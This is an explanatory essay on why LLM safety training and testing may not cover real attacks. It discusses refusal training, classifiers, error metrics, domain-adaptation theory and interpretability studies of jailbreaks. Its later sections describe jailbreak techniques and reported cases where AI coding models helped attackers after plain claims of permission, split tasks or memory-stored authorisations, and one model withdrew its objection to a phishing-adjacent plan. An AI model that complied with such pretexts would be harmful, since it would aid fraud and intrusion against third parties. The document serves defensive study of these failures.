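# The distributional gap between safety training and real-world threats

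## How language models are made safe, and what a distribution is

Developers make language models safe largely by collecting examples of harmful requests, known attacks and harmless requests that look harmful, then training and testing their systems on them. The distributional-gap argument is that these examples cover only a narrow part of what attackers can send, so good test results may be weak evidence that the systems will be protected in use.

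A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. When a developer connects it to tools, it can also act, for instance by running code or filling in a web form. The same model that helps one person debug a website could help another write ransomware, so developers want it to refuse some requests that it is able to fulfill.

That line is often hard to draw. A dual-use request, such as one to find a flaw in software, can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests into four tiers: prohibited uses such as building ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing an exploit, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work such as debugging. Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. Their requests differ from a criminal's in who is asking and under what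 authority, but the wording of a request seldom establishes either.

Attackers have two main ways around a model's training. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its training taught it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, that diverts it from its user's task. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a browser's shopping assistant: a dishonest seller plants text in a product page, and the assistant becomes more likely to recommend the product. Here the user is the victim. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. (Some developers use "prompt injection" more widely, to include users who try to override the instructions of the company running the service.)

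### The stages of the safety pipeline

The safety pipeline is the sequence of safety training, red teaming, benchmark tests, screening classifiers and monitoring that a developer applies to a model. It follows **pretraining**, in which the model learns to predict each next word in a vast body of text from the words before it. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, was pretrained on material that included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Developers clean this material, for example by removing duplicates. They can also remove toxic text, though *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points to research suggesting that this can backfire, because toxic behaviour may be easier to train away later if the pretraining data included such text. After pretraining,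 the model has broad knowledge, some of it dangerous, and does not consistently refuse harmful requests.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In supervised training, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to make such answers more likely. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal, usually with a reason. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model is trained on pairs of answers labelled for safety.

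Safety is only part of the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common formula:

R = α × R_helpful + (1 − α) × R_safety

The weight α typically lies between 0.6 and 0.8. With α = 0.7 and some invented scores, a full answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and −4 for safety, a total of −0.5. A refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety totals 0.3, so training favours the refusal. If the question is harmless, a full answer can score 1 on both counts and total 1.0, so training favours the answer. Without the helpfulness score, the model would tend to refuse legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal.

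OpenAI also trains its models to reason at length before they answer. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits this with helping the models follow the company's safety policies and resist attempts to bypass those policies. In either case, refusal training changes the model's numerical weights. The weights contain no list of forbidden requests that anyone could check, and the model's response to a request unlike its training examples depends on how well the training generalises.

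In **red teaming**, people or programs attack a system on behalf of its developer or an evaluator to find its failures. This takes access to the model, skill and time. Anthropic uses crowd workers, contracted security firms and an automated attacker, which is a model without safeguards that can detect when the system has blocked it, then go back and try another approach. Developers turn transcripts of successful attacks into training examples and regression tests, which check that a new model withstands the jailbreaks that worked on an old one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that practice differs between companies and much of it is undisclosed, so outsiders often learn little about which attacks the testers tried.

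**Benchmark tests** apply a grading rule to a model's responses to a set of prompts and report the result as a percentage. Anthropic uses one set of clearly harmful requests and another of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, both covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It also runs longer conversations in which another model plays a user who gradually steers towards harm. OpenAI bases some of its tests on difficult conversations from real use, which it chose because its existing models did not yet handle them well. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but, as OpenAI cautions, the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

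**Screening classifiers** work alongside the released model. A guard classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Both learn from labelled examples and typically produce a score. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it to a less capable model.

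In choosing labelled examples for its classifiers, Anthropic was partly predicting what people would send. For its cybersecurity classifiers, it collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it believed these make widespread abuse possible. For biology, it worked from a written list of allowed and disallowed content. When the biology classifier blocked too much harmless work, staff revised the list, wrote new training data from it and retrained the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

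**Monitoring in use** is the last stage, and the first in which the whole system faces real attackers. Its inputs are live traffic and reports from outside researchers. Its outputs are alerts, interventions against abusive accounts, and new examples for the earlier stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes offline detection and threat disruption as a layer behind trained refusals and classifiers. Developers use several layers because they expect each one to miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth" and says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The approach is still in use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the version open to everyone.

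### Distributions and average error

A distribution is the range of inputs a system receives and how often each kind occurs. At a library's help desk, 60% of questions might concern opening hours, 30% renewals and 10% research. If research questions rise to 40% in exam season, the distribution has changed even though the kinds of question are the same, and a clerk who knows only the opening hours will do worse. An input is out-of-distribution if its kind is absent or very rare in the data a system was trained on, as a question about a burst pipe would be for the clerk.

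The average error of a system f under a distribution P is

R_P(f) = E_{x~P}[loss(f(x))]

Here x is an input drawn from P, and f(x) is the system's response to it. The loss is a penalty for a mistake, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one. E is the average over many such draws. With that simple loss, R_P(f) is the share of inputs from P that the system gets wrong.

The subscript P matters because the average error depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model wrongly helps with 1% of harmful requests in plain English, 10% of those in less common languages and 40% of those spread over a long conversation (all figures here are invented). If a test contains the three kinds in shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the average error is 0.9% + 0.9% + 0.4% = 2.2%. If attackers send them in shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, the same model's average error is 0.1% + 2% + 28% = 30.1%. A test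 with ten times as many prompts in the original proportions would measure the 2.2% more precisely but would still not measure the 30.1%.

The distributional-gap argument concerns three distributions:

- the safety training data, meaning the examples behind refusal training and the classifiers;
- the test data, meaning benchmark prompts and red-team attacks;
- what attackers send once the system is in use.

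Developers can inspect all of the training and test data because they assembled it. They know the attackers' distribution only through what monitoring catches and what outsiders report, so their knowledge of it excludes attacks that nobody notices.

Test data can be more or less similar to training data. If a developer shuffles one collection of prompts and splits it in two, the halves share a distribution, and a good score shows only that the system has learned that collection. A held-out evaluation is harder because it tests on a whole source or type of data that was kept out of training, though it is still limited to types the developer has thought of. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on short attacks and on attacks spread over several turns, and held out very long inputs, existing jailbreaks and automated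 red-team attacks for testing.

### Natural and adversarial shift

A distribution can shift for two reasons. In a natural shift, users start pasting in longer documents, writing in new languages, or giving a model whole projects instead of single questions. Kramár and colleagues treat the move from short to long inputs as a natural shift. Such a shift can seriously degrade a classifier's performance, but nobody is deliberately exploiting the classifier's mistakes. A developer can retrain on a labeled sample of recent traffic, and the next month's traffic will probably be similar.

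In an adversarial shift, someone looks for the model's weak spot. The attacker in the example above need not keep to a fixed mix of requests. After a few failures in plain English, a sensible attacker tries other languages, then long conversations, and stays with whatever works. The error rate that matters therefore rises from the average towards the worst case, which is 40% in the example, or higher if there is a fourth kind of request that the developer never listed. Retraining also helps less against an adaptive attacker, one who changes method in response to the defence. Shayegani and colleagues describe the same problem in machine-learning systems that predate chatbots, where new defences repeatedly proved of limited use against attacks adapted to them. There are also theoretical reasons to expect that training on some attacks leaves others open.

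### Counting errors

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful help or action the attacker seeks. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, the expected rate is 1% when every try counts as an attempt. If 100 tries count as one attempt, which succeeds when any of them works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its tests by giving the attacker n tries and crediting the model only if it withstands all of them.

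Another model usually judges which attempts succeeded, because there are thousands of answers to grade. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that these judges use different definitions of success and that their false positives inflate the measured success rate. In the example of 1,000 attempts, a judge that identifies all 20 real successes but also mislabels 5% of the 980 failures as successes would count 69 successes, giving a reported rate of 6.9% instead of the true 2%.

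Evaluating a classifier requires two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The table shows invented counts for a classifier that screens 10,000 requests.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

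The false negative rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Even at 2%, more than two thirds of the blocked requests (198 of 288) were harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

A developer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. A stricter setting might let through 4 harmful requests instead of 10, but block several hundred more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin unusually wide for Claude Fable 5. When that model launched in June 2026, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, so it is neither of the two error rates.

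Each error rate also depends on its own distribution of requests. The 2% false positive rate depends on what ordinary users send, which a developer can sample at will. The 10% false negative rate depends on which 100 harmful requests were counted. If attackers switch to a kind of request that the classifier catches only half the time, the top row becomes 50 and 50 and the false negative rate rises to 50%, while the false positive rate stays at 2%. The total number of blocked requests falls from 288 to 248, which would look like a drop in attacks to anyone watching only that total.

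## Why training on some attacks may not protect against others

By 2023 developers were already training their models against jailbreaks that users had shared online, but new jailbreaks kept working. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use as a starting point.

**Mismatched generalization** comes from the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. A model learns from a vast body of text to follow instructions in many languages, formats and encodings, but it learns to refuse from far fewer and less varied examples. The model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form and answer it because its safety training contained no similar requests.

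**Competing objectives** arise when a model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe all at once. An attacker can write a request in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. Such a request can be in plain English, on a subject that the safety training covered thoroughly. The reward formula in the previous section has this kind of trade-off, since safety is only part of the score. Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, and so doubt that more data or a larger model would remove it.

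### The argument step by step

The distributional-gap argument rests mainly on mismatched generalization. It runs as follows:

1. A model can follow instructions in many more forms than its safety training includes.
2. Refusals learned from examples extend to similar requests, but not reliably to every form the model understands.
3. So there are harmful requests that the model can fulfill and will not refuse.
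4. Attackers can find some of them by trial and error.
5. Adding those requests to the training data protects against them and their close relatives, but leaves other gaps open.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models, on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. GPT-4 helped with 3% of the plain requests and Claude with none. The researchers then tried 28 attacks, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. On 317 further requests that they had not seen when designing the attacks, at least one of the three best attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. The best single attack on the original 32 requests worked 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude.

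In the same experiments, new abilities opened new routes for attack. When the researchers disguised the requests in a text encoding, the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful help with 3%. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful help with 34%. However, the most successful role-play attack worked less often on GPT-4 (75% of requests) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%).

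Claude v1.3 came closest to a direct test of whether training on some attacks protects against others. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. The model even refused a harmless question when Wei and colleagues put it inside the same role-play prompts. But an encoding attack worked on 38% of requests to Claude, compared with 34% for GPT-4. The training seems to have protected against one family of attacks, with some over-refusal, and done little against others. However, Wei and colleagues inferred this without access to either model's training data, and they describe their confirmation of both explanations as indirect.

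The weakest part of the argument is the claim that refusals do not extend reliably beyond the training examples. Learning from a small sample does not always produce narrow behaviour, and developers had reported that safety training carried over to languages it barely covered. Later tests of how far refusals extend in trained models had mixed results.

Attackers can combine techniques, and no developer can collect good examples of every combination. Twenty simple techniques form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The strongest attacks in Wei and colleagues' tests were combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model can withstand each technique separately and still fail when an attacker combines them.

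### A bound on error under a new distribution

Domain adaptation, an older branch of machine learning, studies what happens when people train a classifier on one kind of data and use it on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and must then work for a new user. They proved that

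ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

Here h is a classifier that gives each input one of two labels, such as harmful or harmless. S, the source, is the distribution it learned from, and T, the target, is the distribution it meets in use. The terms are:

- **ε_T(h)**, the target error: h's average error on T, which is what a developer wants to know.
- **ε_S(h)**, the source error: h's average error on S, which a developer can measure.
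- **d(S,T)**, the divergence: a measure of how differently the two distributions look to classifiers of the same family as h. Take any two classifiers from that family and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The largest difference that any pair can produce, doubled, is d. It lies between 0 and 2.
- **λ**: the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

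The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. If both make few mistakes on S, they mostly agree there. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement can rise by at most ½ d(S,T) between S and T. So if d is small, h also mostly agrees with h* on T, where h* makes few mistakes. Adding up the possible errors shows that ε_T(h) is at most ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on S and T.

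Suppose a guard classifier has a source error of 2%, the divergence is 0.3 and λ is 3%. The target error is then at most 2% + 15% + 3% = 20%. It could also be 1%, so a high upper bound is not evidence of a high error. For instance, requests typed entirely in capitals are easy to tell from requests in ordinary type, so the divergence between them can be large, but a classifier that ignores capitalisation would do equally well on both.

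When attacks differ greatly from the training data, d approaches 2 and the bound passes 100%, so it rules out no error rate. The theorem therefore supports only a modest version of the distributional-gap argument, namely that low error on familiar attacks does not guarantee low error on unfamiliar ones. It cannot show that safety training will fail on unfamiliar attacks.

The bound is useful for separating the sources of error, but practical obstacles also prevent it from giving the developer of a large model a usable number. Ben-David and colleagues show that this type of divergence can be estimated from unlabelled samples by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The easier they are to tell apart, the greater the divergence. But this requires a sample of the target, which developers lack for unnoticed attacks, and an adaptive attacker can make any estimate out of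 date. The version of the theorem for finite samples also has an extra term that grows with the complexity of the family of classifiers. For neural networks with billions of weights, that term would exceed 100% on any realistic number of prompts.

### When identical requests need different answers

The term λ covers a problem that more data cannot solve. For example, a classifier might receive 1,000 identically worded requests for help stress-testing a server, 990 from the server's owners and 10 from intruders. If it sees only the text, it has no basis for treating the intruders differently.

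| Decision | Wrong decisions | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Block all | 990 | 0% | 100% |
| Block a random 30% | about 304 | 70% | 30% |

Blocking at random trades one kind of error for the other, and the two error rates always add up to 100%. Allowing everything makes the fewest mistakes but stops no intruders.

Ben-David and colleagues' definitions allow for this, because the correct label of an input can be a fraction. Here the text is harmful 1% of the time. If the training data and the traffic in use both have this mix, the divergence is zero, but λ is still 1% + 1% = 2%. If intruders instead send 900 of every 1,000 such requests in use, allowing everything produces errors of 1% on the source and 90% on the target, so λ rises to 91%. Blocking everything would be worse, at 99% + 10% = 109%. The divergence remains zero because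 the text has not changed. A classifier can therefore fail even when its training examples match real traffic word for word.

More coverage would therefore not close this part of the gap. With ten thousand more copies of the request, the developer could estimate more precisely what share comes from intruders, but still could not identify which requests they sent. The classifier needs different information, such as the account's history or proof that the user controls the server. A user's claim in the prompt to have permission does not provide this information, because an intruder can make the same claim, and attackers do.

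λ can also be high for a reason that developers can fix. If a guard classifier is too simple to read an encoding, it will misjudge encoded requests however many labelled examples it sees, while a more capable classifier could learn to judge them correctly. Wei and colleagues make a related point when they call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A better model would not help with the 1,000 identical requests.

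### What safety training changed inside a model

The theorem treats the classifier as a black box. Jain, Lubana and colleagues looked inside models in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) to find out what safety training had changed and why the change didn't stop some attacks. They worked mainly with small models and an artificial language, so they knew exactly which inputs the safety data contained.

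Each input in this language combined *task tokens*, which stood for an instruction, with *text tokens*, which stood for its subject. Neither was harmful alone, but some combinations were unsafe. In the researchers' analogy, designing a bicycle and giving the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is not. Each task replaced symbols with other symbols according to a fixed rule. The models first learned the language, then the tasks, and finally went through safety training, which taught them to output a single "null" token for unsafe combinations.

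To imitate mismatched generalization, the researchers created extra task tokens that did the same job as familiar ones but never appeared in the safety data, much like a familiar request in a language that safety training left out. To imitate competing objectives, they mixed safe and unsafe material in one input. They compared three safety training methods: supervised training on preferred answers, direct preference optimization (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and unlearning (which also pushes the model away from undesired answers).

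All three methods made only a small change to the weights. If W is a matrix of weights before safety training and ΔW is the change, then the layer's response to an activation a becomes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

For familiar unsafe inputs, ΔWa was substantial and pointed in a direction that the original weights could hardly produce, so it distinguished unsafe inputs from safe ones. For safe inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, and the model behaved much as before. To check that ΔW was responsible, the researchers scaled it up beyond its trained size. For supervised training, the weakest method, this made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs.

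Successful attacks produced activations that resembled those of safe inputs. This made ΔWa, the change due to safety training, small, so the output was close to Wa, the response from before safety training. The model could still refuse, but the unfamiliar inputs did not trigger the part of the weights that produced refusals.

Wei and colleagues' two categories describe how an attacker writes an input, and they may not correspond to two separate mechanisms inside the model. The most successful attack, at 97.2% against one version of preference optimization, imitated competing objectives by mixing safe and unsafe text, but its activations also resembled those of safe inputs. Another attack based on competing objectives, which asked for a safe and an unsafe task together, succeeded only 31.5% of the time.

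Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and similar weight changes in Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of the artificial language. But they examined the models' internals only for attacks that had succeeded, and today's leading models are far larger and are often trained to reason about safety policies before they answer. The study shows one way narrow training can produce narrow protection, but it does not establish that current models work this way.

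### Other explanations of jailbreaks

Researchers have not settled on a single explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the specific reasons safeguards fail are not sufficiently understood, though it builds on Wei and colleagues' two categories. Some alternative explanations conflict with the distributional-gap argument, and others mostly restate it.

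In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated why a jailbreak written for one model often works on another. They ran 10,329 attack prompts, made from 33 techniques and 313 harmful requests, on 20 open-weight models, and took ten answers to each prompt. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts, by checking whether both models placed the same prompts close together internally. Strong jailbreaks always transferred well between highly similar models. Jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models, so similarity was not necessary for transfer.

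The researchers then deliberately increased the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated, even though the imitating model was not trained on any of the other's responses to harmful requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. They recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers.

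The experiment is good evidence that shared representations help jailbreaks transfer, but weaker evidence against the distributional-gap argument. If two models represent text similarly and their safety training omits similar kinds of input, they should fail on many of the same attacks. Narrow training data could explain why the gaps exist, while representations determine where they lie. The main practical lesson may be that different companies' safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, so building them separately offers less protection than it seems to.

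A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, interprets jailbreaks as **goal misgeneralization**, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one on its training data but differs from it elsewhere. On this reading, the model learned cruder cues that led to refusals in training, rather than the rule "do not help people cause serious harm", and an unusual prompt removes those cues. The post argues that ordinary lack of robustness does not fully explain jailbreaks, because models often appear to know that a request is harmful and answer it anyway.

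On this account, attacks are still out-of-distribution, but collecting more examples may not solve the problem, because a model could learn another crude cue from each new batch. Commenters on the post offered two other readings. One was that a model can play many characters, and some jailbreaks replace the well-behaved assistant with a character without its scruples. The other was that some jailbreaks deceive an assistant whose values are sound. On that reading, the fault lies in the model's gullibility, since helping might be the right decision if the invented story were true. As in the server example, the system lacks a way to check the facts.

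Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue on statistical grounds that jailbreaks cannot be fully prevented. They divide a prompt into a *concept*, which is its subject, and a *query*, which is the way of asking, and let the attacker change only the query. They count a prompt as a jailbreak if the total probability of a harmful answer reaches a small threshold p. With p at 1%, an attacker might need about 100 tries to get one. Under their assumptions, the probability that a safety-trained model has a jailbreak within the attacker's reach is at least

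1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a_ε))

Φ(a_ε) lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 as the attacker's reach ε grows, or as possible harmful answers outnumber safe ones. γ_s measures how strongly safety training concentrates models in the region that the attacker cannot reach. If Φ(a_ε) is 0.95 and γ_s is 2, the probability of a jailbreak is at least 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 90%. If γ_s is 20, this lower bound falls to zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a jailbreak is possible. The theorem therefore allows for very effective safety training, but Su and colleagues consider it unrealistic because people can write only a limited number of safe answers to counter all the harmful ones.

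The theorem depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but still possible. Su and colleagues support this with evidence that simple changes to how a model selects its words can bring such answers back. The second is that an attacker can shift the model's output towards harm by a given amount, ε. The theorem does not show how hard it would be to find a query that does this. Su and colleagues also note that their framework may not capture conversations with several turns.

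How hard a jailbreak is to find matters a great deal in practice. Discussing an earlier impossibility proof, one commenter on the forum post noted that every password system has an input that defeats it, the correct password, and that the system is secure because that input is too hard to find. Even if some jailbreak always exists, developers can still reduce how often attacks succeed. Su and colleagues' modification to safety training lowered the average attack success rate on one benchmark from 42% to 37%.

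### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ on whether a model internally detects harm when a jailbreak succeeds. If the jailbreak works because an unfamiliar input looks safe to the model, the model should not detect the harm. If the model has competing objectives, has learned crude cues for refusal or is playing another character, it may detect the harm but still not refuse.

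Researchers can look for the two signs separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction in a model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

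Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, applied this approach to successful jailbreaks of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three types of attack left three different patterns at the end of the prompt:

| Attack type | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

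The code attack fits the idea that unfamiliar inputs look safe to the model. The persona attack does not, since the model had a harm signal and answered anyway. In the rewording attack, the model had a refusal signal but no harm signal, then gave a harmful answer, which none of the explanations clearly predicts. Jailbreaks probably don't all have the same explanation.

Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. They suggest that the model had already committed to helping by then. The signal's return is only limited evidence against the idea that the model is thoroughly deceived, because the researchers identified the signal by comparing harmful text with ordinary harmless text. The signal may therefore partly reflect a dangerous subject rather than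 a judgement that helping is wrong.

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) controlled for subject matter by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and kind of output. They then measured how much of the internal difference between the two requests survived when they put both inside a role-play prompt. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as without the role play, and 0 means it has disappeared in the relevant direction.

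Across three model families, the difference stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened at the point where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes at that point made the models refuse again, which is causal evidence that the changes mattered. The weakening may reconcile the persona result with Jain and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks look safe. Jain and colleagues examined activations around the start of the output, where the difference could already have faded, while Chowdhury and colleagues could still see it earlier in the prompt.

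Chowdhury and colleagues also divided their role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. A part that had little effect alone could become influential when the others were present. A developer who trained against each part separately could miss these combined effects.

Measurements like these cannot distinguish a coverage gap from goal misgeneralization, because in both cases a model could recognise harm in an unfamiliar setting but fail to connect it to a refusal. A better test would be to train a model to refuse in increasingly varied settings while holding out an entire family of attacks. If the model refused the held-out attacks more reliably as the training settings became more varied, wider coverage would be teaching it something general. If every family needed its own examples, as the results for Claude v1.3 suggest, the model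 would appear to be learning separate cues. The result could differ between models, so testing a small open model would not establish the answer for the strongest ones.

Researchers could test the shared-representations explanation by giving two copies of one pretrained model different safety data, for example role-play attacks for one and encoded requests for the other. They would need to confirm that the copies still represented harmless text similarly. If the same attacks then broke both copies, their shared representations would seem to be the cause. If each copy resisted the attacks it had trained on but not the other's, the choice of training examples would be the better explanation. Angell and colleagues' comparison of 20 existing models could not separate these explanations, because models from different families differed in both pretraining and safety training.

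For requests like the 1,000 server tests, the useful experiment would keep the training examples the same and give the system verified information about who is asking. If errors fell sharply, that would mean the system had lacked context, and that training on more attacks would not have helped.

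## What attackers have been seen to do

In many recorded cases of misuse, people asked for help in plain language and claimed to have permission. The distributional-gap argument rests on the assumption that attackers look for inputs that a model's safety training never covered, and some do. The evidence comes mainly from files that attackers left on their own machines and from AI developers' reports on accounts they have banned.

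### Logs from attackers' own machines

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-intelligence arm, published a study of prompt logs left by hackers who used AI coding tools. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can all leave such logs on the user's computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers exposed the files online through their own security mistakes. Unlike developers' reports, these logs can include conversations that no developer flagged, and they cover several companies' products.

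Cisco Talos found people using AI in three ways. Some used it to write malicious code. Others used it to expand criminal operations such as fraud. Many used it to look for security flaws, often saying they wanted to claim a bug bounty, a payment companies offer to outsiders who report flaws.

Some people in the last group were probably doing nothing wrong. One had given the model a bounty programme's lists of the systems researchers could and could not test, along with the payment for each type of flaw. The model helped produce more than 40 findings, and the investigators judged the work legitimate. In other cases they could not tell whether a person had a client or had invented one to get past the model's safeguards, even though they had far more evidence than a guard classifier that reads one request at a time.

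In most cases, the investigators report, the user simply claimed to have permission for the work and the model complied. They found no sophisticated encoding. Users claimed to own the target, or described the job as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants legally break into practice systems. Some split a job across several sessions and files. Others wrote a general authorisation into the model's persistent memory so that it applied to every later session. The table gives some of the cases.

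| Operation | How the user presented it | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for cryptocurrency fraud | Security testing, with all targets approved in advance | Helped build it |
| Attacks on apps inside Telegram | Work for an AI persona described as a malicious hacker | Refused, so the user switched to an uncensored model |
| Unauthorised access to live camera feeds | A capture-the-flag contest | Carried out much of the work, in sessions with over 4,200 tool actions |
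| Hephaestus, an automated toolkit used against targets mainly in Southeast Asia | Small tasks in neutral language, divided among more than a dozen agents | Rarely or never objected |

In one case, a user with little programming knowledge asked a model for software to carry out a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic from many machines. The user claimed to be testing protection for a home network. The model asked about the target, accepted the answers and built basic working tools. It objected only after later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. It then objected repeatedly, although the user insisted that the devices were virtual machines.

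This conversation was a successful attack overall because the user already had the basic tools, but a test that graded only the model's last reply would count it as a refusal. The model's late objections still helped somewhat, since the user depended on it for repairs and had to keep arguing to get them.

At the start of that conversation the model had little evidence of harm, as in the earlier example of identically worded requests for server tests. It had plenty of evidence in another case, where the operator of a bulk-email platform planned to message a huge list of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", partly because many recipients had never signed up with the sender. When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the site, the model withdrew its objection and supplied its own explanation for why the files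 carried other companies' names.

The camera case was similar because the supposed contest targets were live commercial services. A better model could have caught some of these users by checking their claims against the evidence it had, even without knowing who they were. Training on more unusual prompts would probably not teach a model to do this.

The models refused some requests. When an apparent novice requested a test of a company's systems, the model asked for a bounty programme's web address or a written agreement. The model also refused to run an exploit against a public website for another user, a Portuguese speaker who may have been doing some legitimate consultancy. In other sessions, the same user made short claims of ownership, and the model then helped with password attacks.

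Cisco Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection", but it does not report how many requests the logs contain or how many the models refused, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from the study. These case studies could have come from models that refused nine in ten malicious requests. The study is good evidence that simple pretexts work on several companies' products, but weak evidence of how often they work.

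The sample also overrepresents careless people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 attackers use plain claims of permission and 400 use encodings, and that 10% of the first group but only 1% of the second expose their logs. Investigators would find 60 logs with plain claims and 4 with encodings, so plain claims would make up 94% of the sample but only 60% of the attackers. People who are careless about security can still be skilled, and some of those in the study built elaborate systems. But the absence of encoding from the logs does not show that it is rare among attackers who keep their logs hidden.

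### What developers report about banned accounts

Developers can see misuse by people who never expose their files, if something draws attention to the account. The largest count is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Four fifths of the users had misused Claude Code. About 67% had sought help developing malware, and 6.5% had used the model to move between machines inside a network.

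This looks less like ordinary professional work than much of the activity in the Cisco logs. One reason may be that the researchers chose accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify. Another is that they classified each user's overall activity from summaries, not the wording of each request. Code that collects files from a computer could belong to spyware or to a backup program. The count therefore doesn't measure what share of the requests would have looked suspicious on their own.

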